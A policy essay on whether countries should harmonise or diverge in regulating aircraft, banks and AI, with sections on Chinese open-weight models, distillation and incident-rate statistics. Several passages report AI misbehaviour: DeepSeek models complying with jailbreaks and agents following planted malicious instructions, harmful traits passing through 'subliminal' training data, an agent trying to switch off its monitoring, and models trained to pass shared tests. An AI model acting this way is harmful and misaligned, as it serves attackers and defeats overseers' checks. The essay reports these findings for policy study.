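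The American law doesn't cover aircraft registered elsewhere, but Boeing plans to fit the upgrade to the whole fleet. It had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, according to ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026). Few passengers have benefited yet. The FAA told airlines not to expect instructions for installing the hardware until it had certified the 737-10. In early December, the first 737-10 was still awaiting delivery to the Canadian airline WestJet. Canada's regulator expects to finish its review in early 2027, according to Johnsson and Slutsken's *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (2026).

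Boeing had proposed to develop the upgrade within two years, but the FAA certified it almost six years after EASA let the MAX fly again. Existing aircraft had to wait too because the upgrade was linked to a new model. EASA considered the MAX safe without the upgrade, so in its judgement the delay only deprived passengers of an extra margin of safety.

It made sense for Boeing to sell one compliant design everywhere rather than make a separate version for Europe. With two designs, Boeing would have had to certify and support both, and airlines would have found it harder to move pilots and sell used aircraft between regions. Passengers elsewhere also wouldn't have preferred an aircraft with less reliable warnings.

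### Chinese open-weight models abroad

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. A Brazilian company that downloads a Chinese model avoids the developer's online filters but still gets the post-training, which Chinese developers design partly to pass their country's content tests. That is why DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers even when people ran it outside DeepSeek's service.

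The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

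Only the last result closely matches what Chinese rules demand. The other two may mean that DeepSeek spent less effort on security, since China's standard also tells developers to prevent many kinds of harmful answers. Some of the American models were available only through their makers' services, which can add filters that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. Eric Hartford, who makes versions of open models with their refusals removed, called the evaluation political and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. His objection is fair with regard to espionage, but a model can be easy to misuse without containing a backdoor.

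Foreign users can train away much of the political restriction. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts, based on some 300 topics that China censors. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller model from the same project resisted censorship. But some refusals in line with Chinese government positions returned in a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Perhaps the retraining had changed some weights so slightly that compression rounded the changes away.

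A company that retrains a model needs to test the exact copy it will use. It also has to know what to look for, because retraining on 300 topics may not fix a false answer about another topic. If the original developer filtered facts out of the training data, the company has to supply those facts.

### Behaviour that passes from one model to another

Developers often use distillation, a cheap method of training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used it to turn Llama 3.3, an open model from the American company Meta, into a reasoning model that imitates R1. Rager and colleagues found signs of Chinese censorship in this model too, so an American base model had acquired restrictions from a Chinese one. DeepSeek did this training itself, but a foreign company that trained its own model on R1's answers could import the same restrictions without intending to.

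A developer that trains its model on text from a foreign model could remove the political answers first, but that may not always be enough to keep out the foreign model's political leanings. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training, although the lists never mentioned animals. Lists from a model with harmful tendencies passed on those tendencies too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

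The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Hidden transfer is therefore a greater concern for a company that uses one Qwen model to train another than for one that uses Qwen to train Llama. The experiment didn't test political censorship, so it is unclear whether national restrictions can spread this way.

### What decides whether harm or improvement spreads

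Shared components can spread a weakness as easily as an improvement, so it matters whether anyone can retire the old version. Browser makers responded to Logjam, an attack on encrypted connections, by rejecting the short primes it exploited, which protected their users even on websites that nobody had updated. Aviation regulators can ground aircraft that miss the deadline for a required fix. A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a better version later, but it can't recall the old copies or repair the products others have built on them.

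Companies keep old designs because compatibility has immediate benefits, while the harms may appear much later and affect other people. The Boeing 737's cockpit alerts follow an approach from the 1960s. Under certain conditions, the certification rules let Boeing assess inherited parts against the standards in force when it first introduced them. Each new generation of the aircraft relied more on angle-of-attack data, but the old architecture made a third sensor expensive to add.

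A fix spreads most easily when applying it everywhere takes less work than maintaining two versions, as with a browser update. But a Chinese model with its political restrictions removed would probably fail China's content tests, so the developer would have to keep the restricted version for its home market. Foreign companies would then have to remove the restrictions again from each new release.

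The encryption case is also relevant to proposals that the United States allow some countries only a weaker version of its AI models. The danger to Americans would be greater if American systems had to work with the weaker version than if it merely existed abroad, which wouldn't make them less safe. For example, a bank's AI agent might have to accept a foreign agent's weaker security checks to do business with it.

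## Whether divergent rules work as an experiment

Shared components can spread one country's mistake to all the others. This is a reason to let rules differ, and different rules might also show which safety design works best. But countries learn little from these differences unless someone compares the results and governments can act on them.

### States as laboratories

In 1932, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single state may "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country" (*Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*). He admitted that nobody knew whether limiting competition would help in the Depression, and that it might make things worse. But engineers had learned to build aircraft by trial and error, and he wanted courts to let governments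 learn the same way.

In *Environmental Federalism*, the economist Wallace Oates gives emissions trading as an example. Many state and local governments let polluters trade emission permits before Congress created a national scheme in 1990 to reduce acid rain. These earlier schemes showed that trading could work and exposed flaws in its design. Oates doubts that the national scheme would have existed without them.

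Different rules can be useful even if nobody learns from them, because places differ. In 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the arsenic allowed in drinking water nationwide by 80 per cent. According to Oates, the change cost less than $1 a year per household in a large district such as New York City, but over $300 in very small districts.

### Banks that failed together

In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that uniform rules helped turn an American housing slump into a global financial crisis. The Basel Accords are international standards that require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Before the crisis, the amount required depended on the accords' risk rating for each type of asset.

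| What the bank does with $1,000 | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Lends it to a company | $80 |
| Lends it to a home buyer | $40 |
| Buys highly rated securities backed by mortgages | $16 |
| Buys US government bonds | $0 |

The $40 of capital behind one $1,000 mortgage could support $2,500 of mortgage-backed securities. Banks in many countries bought these securities, including some based on loans to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices kept rising. When house prices fell, lenders stopped accepting the securities as collateral. Banks had to sell at the same time, often because they used similar risk models, and the sales pushed the securities' prices down further.

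Romano's main evidence is that banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which had no such incentive from Basel. Banks differ from hedge funds in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that Basel was the cause. Romano accepts that banks also copy each other without any rule, and that American regulators could have demanded more capital on their own. A Bank of England paper, *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation* (2018), presents evidence that a later version of the accords may have reduced British banks' incentive to make risky mortgage loans.

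Romano doesn't object to every uniform rule. A fixed ratio of capital to total assets wouldn't have favoured mortgages, so banks would have had less reason to make the same bet. Similarly, if every country required a safety case for AI, developers could still build different safeguards, whereas requiring the same filter everywhere would let a single flaw affect everyone.

### Many users of one algorithm

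Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm throughout an industry. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of AI agents that buy freight services, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found in 2021 that companies that all adopt the same algorithm can end up worse off overall because they all make the same mistakes. This can happen even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each company has. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good job applicants, while recruiters at two companies each wrongly reject 25 per cent, independently of each other. If both companies use the algorithm, 20 per cent of good applicants are rejected twice, compared with about 6 per cent if both rely on their recruiters.

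Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than many critics think. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or several. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together contain more information than one, and are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of applicants a chance. Companies could get the same benefit by combining the algorithms into one, but it is unclear whether this is practical.

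The number of accidents isn't fixed, so the argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to safety. If ten chatbots use the same filter, a criminal who finds a way around it can misuse all ten.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors, and that models from different companies sometimes did so almost perfectly. Two countries could therefore require different models and still see the same failures.

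### Costs and risks of divergence

Companies have to pay for every additional version, and governments may not run enough experiments. Suppose a trial of a new safeguard would cost one country $30 million, and ten countries would each gain $10 million from knowing the result. The trial is worth $100 million in total, but no country would spend $30 million alone to gain $10 million, and each would rather wait for a neighbour to run it.

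Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, analysed this free-riding with a model of two regions that choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one. Both regions learn from either region's trial. A central government considers the benefit to both, so it experiments more than separate governments if the policy is likely to work similarly in both places. Separate governments may experiment more if there are several new policies, because each learns more by testing one its neighbour isn't testing.

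Strumpf assumes that a central government must use one policy everywhere. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that it can try different policies in different regions. Policy experiments therefore do not require countries to have different rules.

Governments also copy policies without evaluating them. Strumpf mentions a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typing errors.

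Regulatory arbitrage could also lead governments to weaken their rules to attract companies. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, explains when this is likely. If small governments have a full range of taxes and don't try to outmanoeuvre each other, competition can lead them to choose sensible standards. If they depend on taxing businesses that can move away, strict rules also cost them tax revenue, so they tend to set lax standards. Three studies found no race to the bottom after the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility for the environment in the 1980s. This finding may not apply to AI, because voters breathe their own state's air but may care less about people abroad who are harmed by an AI model developed in their state.

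Brandeis's argument depends on the rest of the country being safe from the experiment. Oates similarly distinguishes between kinds of pollution. The quality of local drinking water can depend almost entirely on local decisions, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Acid rain is in between because it mostly affects places downwind.

AI harms also vary in how far they spread. A companion chatbot that makes people dependent mainly harms its users, so one country can try weaker rules largely at its own risk. A sexual deepfake can harm someone in another country. A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon endangers people everywhere, whichever country's rules allowed its release.

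### What a useful experiment needs

Countries can learn which rule is safer if six conditions hold:

- The rules lead to a real difference in design, not just in paperwork.
- Both countries measure the same harm in the same way.
- There are enough incidents to distinguish a real effect from chance.
- The users are similar, or researchers can adjust for the differences.
- Governments or companies publish the results.
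- Countries can switch to the better design afterwards.

Comparing the rules requires countries to measure incidents the same way, because a country that looks harder finds more of them. Suppose one country has 40 incidents and records all of them, while another has 80 and records half. Both report 40, so the safer rule appears to have no effect.

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act define reportable harms differently. California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct EU counterparts. Neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

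Public databases don't fill this gap. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists reported more of its failures. To compare two countries' rules, researchers would also need to know how much people used AI in each.

### How many incidents a comparison takes

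Suppose two countries have different rules for the same kind of chatbot, and people use it equally in both. Researchers want to know whether Country B's rule halves the rate of serious incidents. If the rules make no difference, Country A's expected share of the incidents is 1/2. If Country B's rule halves the rate, Country A's expected share is 2/3, because it has an average of two incidents for every one in Country B.

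The researchers use a test with a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real halving. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. The total number of incidents they need is

*N* = (1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3))² ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)²

= (0.980 + 0.396)² ÷ 0.0278

≈ 68

Researchers would expect about 45 of the 68 incidents in Country A and 23 in Country B. Smaller effects take far more data to detect, with a reduction of one fifth requiring about 630 incidents compared with about nine for a reduction of nine tenths.

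The time this takes depends on how common the harm is. The rates below are invented.

| Harm | Incidents a year in A | Incidents a year in B | Time to reach 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collision | 1,000 | 500 | 17 days |
| Serious injury | 20 | 10 | 2.3 years |
| Rare fatal failure | 2 | 1 | 23 years |
| Catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.01 | About 2,300 years |

Countries can therefore compare how well their rules prevent frequent harms, but not catastrophes. Even for rare fatal failures, the comparison would take too long, because developers would replace the software many times in 23 years. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. If one faulty update causes 50 injuries in a day, those injuries provide much less evidence than 50 separate failures would.

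For catastrophic harms, researchers could count warning signs rather than the harms themselves. One such sign is an AI agent trying to switch off its own monitoring. Warning signs are more common than catastrophes, and a rule that reduces them may also make a catastrophe less likely. But a developer could train its model to avoid the behaviour that regulators count without removing the underlying danger.

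### How the earlier cases meet these conditions

None of the earlier cases meets all six conditions.

| Case | Real difference | Common measure | Enough incidents | Similar users | Published results | Able to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Yes | Partly | Not yet in Europe | No | Partly | Yes |
| Chest X-ray software | Yes | No | Probably | Partly | Partly | After approval |
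| iCloud encryption | Yes | No | Unknown | No | No | Partly |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | No | Unknown | No | Partly | Yes |
| Rules on severe AI risks | Little so far | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Airbags come closest to working as an experiment, but the later comparison of injury risk in American and European cars was too imprecise to show which were safer. The clearest evidence came from within the United States, where researchers compared deaths before and after carmakers weakened their airbags. Drivers, roads and accident records changed much less between two model years than they differ between continents. Countries may therefore learn more when one of them changes its rules and measures the effect than when two have different rules for decades.

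### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk AI systems for its pilot in 2025. Its AI agency later drew on the pilot in publishing 16 guides to complying with the Act.

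These guides may help other companies, but they don't show whether the Act's requirements prevent harm. Twelve different systems are too few to measure this unless failures are very common. In the best-known evaluation of a sandbox, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in Britain's financial technology sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it. This suggests investors valued the regulator's attention, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer.

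A sandbox could produce better evidence if the regulator assigned safeguards at random. For example, half the users of a companion chatbot could get a break reminder every two hours and the other half every three hours. Both groups would live in the same country and use the same model, so a difference in dependence would probably be due to the frequency of the reminders. This wouldn't require two countries to have different laws.

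### Why switching is hard

Two closely watched AI rules changed before they could produce any results. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements, and Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. Changing a rule becomes harder once companies have built systems to comply with it.

Suppose a regulator asks for incident logs in a temporary format while it waits for a proper standard. Within three years, companies have written software for this format, inspectors have learned to read it and customers require it in contracts. A better format then has to be good enough to justify changing all of this. Each company also has a reason to wait until the others have switched.

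The EU's INSPIRE directive, which aimed to make geographic data compatible across Europe, had a similar problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that Greece and Italy kept one system for domestic data and another for data that met EU requirements. It attributes this to distrust of central mandates and concern about control over data. It also warns that the largest AI companies may set their own technical standards before official ones exist, which would make later harmonisation difficult. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google has promoted its own standard for communication between AI agents.

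Uniform rules can be just as hard to change. Romano observes that the Basel Accords still treat mortgages more favourably than corporate loans, even after the crisis. Many countries must agree to any revision, and some have protected assets that matter to their own banks. When rules differ, a country can at least change its own without waiting for the others.

### The AI Act as an experiment

The EU's AI Act may be more open to change than it looks. Crum describes it as a form of experimentalist governance, in which governments share broad goals, try different methods, watch each other's results and copy what works. The Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves technical details to standards bodies and codes of practice, which also draw on experience outside the EU.

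Crum also sees two competing strategies within the Act. National authorities mainly supervise high-risk uses, such as hiring software, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The EU might need fewer rules on uses if controls on the models work well. But if controls on uses work better, they could determine what developers have to change in the models.

This makes the Act adaptable but not a good experiment, because both strategies will apply to the same people at the same time. If harm decreases, researchers will struggle to tell which strategy was responsible. The EU could still learn from complaints, inspections and failed products. These can reveal that a requirement is unworkable, even if they can't show how many injuries it prevents.

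### How countries could learn more from each other

The easiest improvement would be a common incident report form that records what happened, how severe the harm was, which model version was involved and how many people were using it. Governments could keep their own rules and deadlines, and companies would have to write only one report. The form would also have to cover near misses, or it would provide little information about the rarest dangers.

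Governments could also share tests but set their own pass marks. If everyone used the same 1,000 attempts to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, one country might allow ten successes and another none. NanoDefine, a European project on nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles, shows that shared measurement is possible. According to Faveri and colleagues, laboratories had used inconsistent methods to decide which materials met the EU's definition, so researchers, companies and regulators from 11 countries developed common ones. But particle size is much easier to define than the safety of an AI model, and developers might train their models to pass a shared test. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often.

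Mutual recognition could make the comparison fairer, because people in the same country would use both designs. But if one set of rules were cheaper to meet, most companies would choose it, and the other design might disappear before anyone had compared the two. Faveri and colleagues note that competing AI certification schemes don't yet have mutual recognition agreements.

*For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014) proposes a way to allow experiments within an international agreement. A country that wanted to depart from the Basel banking rules would submit its plan to other regulators for review. They would monitor the effects of any plan they approved and withdraw permission if the risk to the global financial system increased. The same procedure could let a country try a new form of AI oversight, though a country with a leading AI developer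 might refuse to let others veto its plans.

Countries could still free-ride by waiting for others to run the trials. Andrews (2015) describes work by Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, that suggests letting states experiment first and harmonising their rules later. A state that expects everyone to eventually adopt a common policy has more reason to test one that others could use.

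Agreed minimum rules make most sense where one country's failure could harm everyone. Governments can't compare rates of catastrophe, so they would have to choose the minimum using tests, near misses and expert judgement. For example, they could all require developers to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, but let each country decide how often a companion chatbot must remind its users to take a break.
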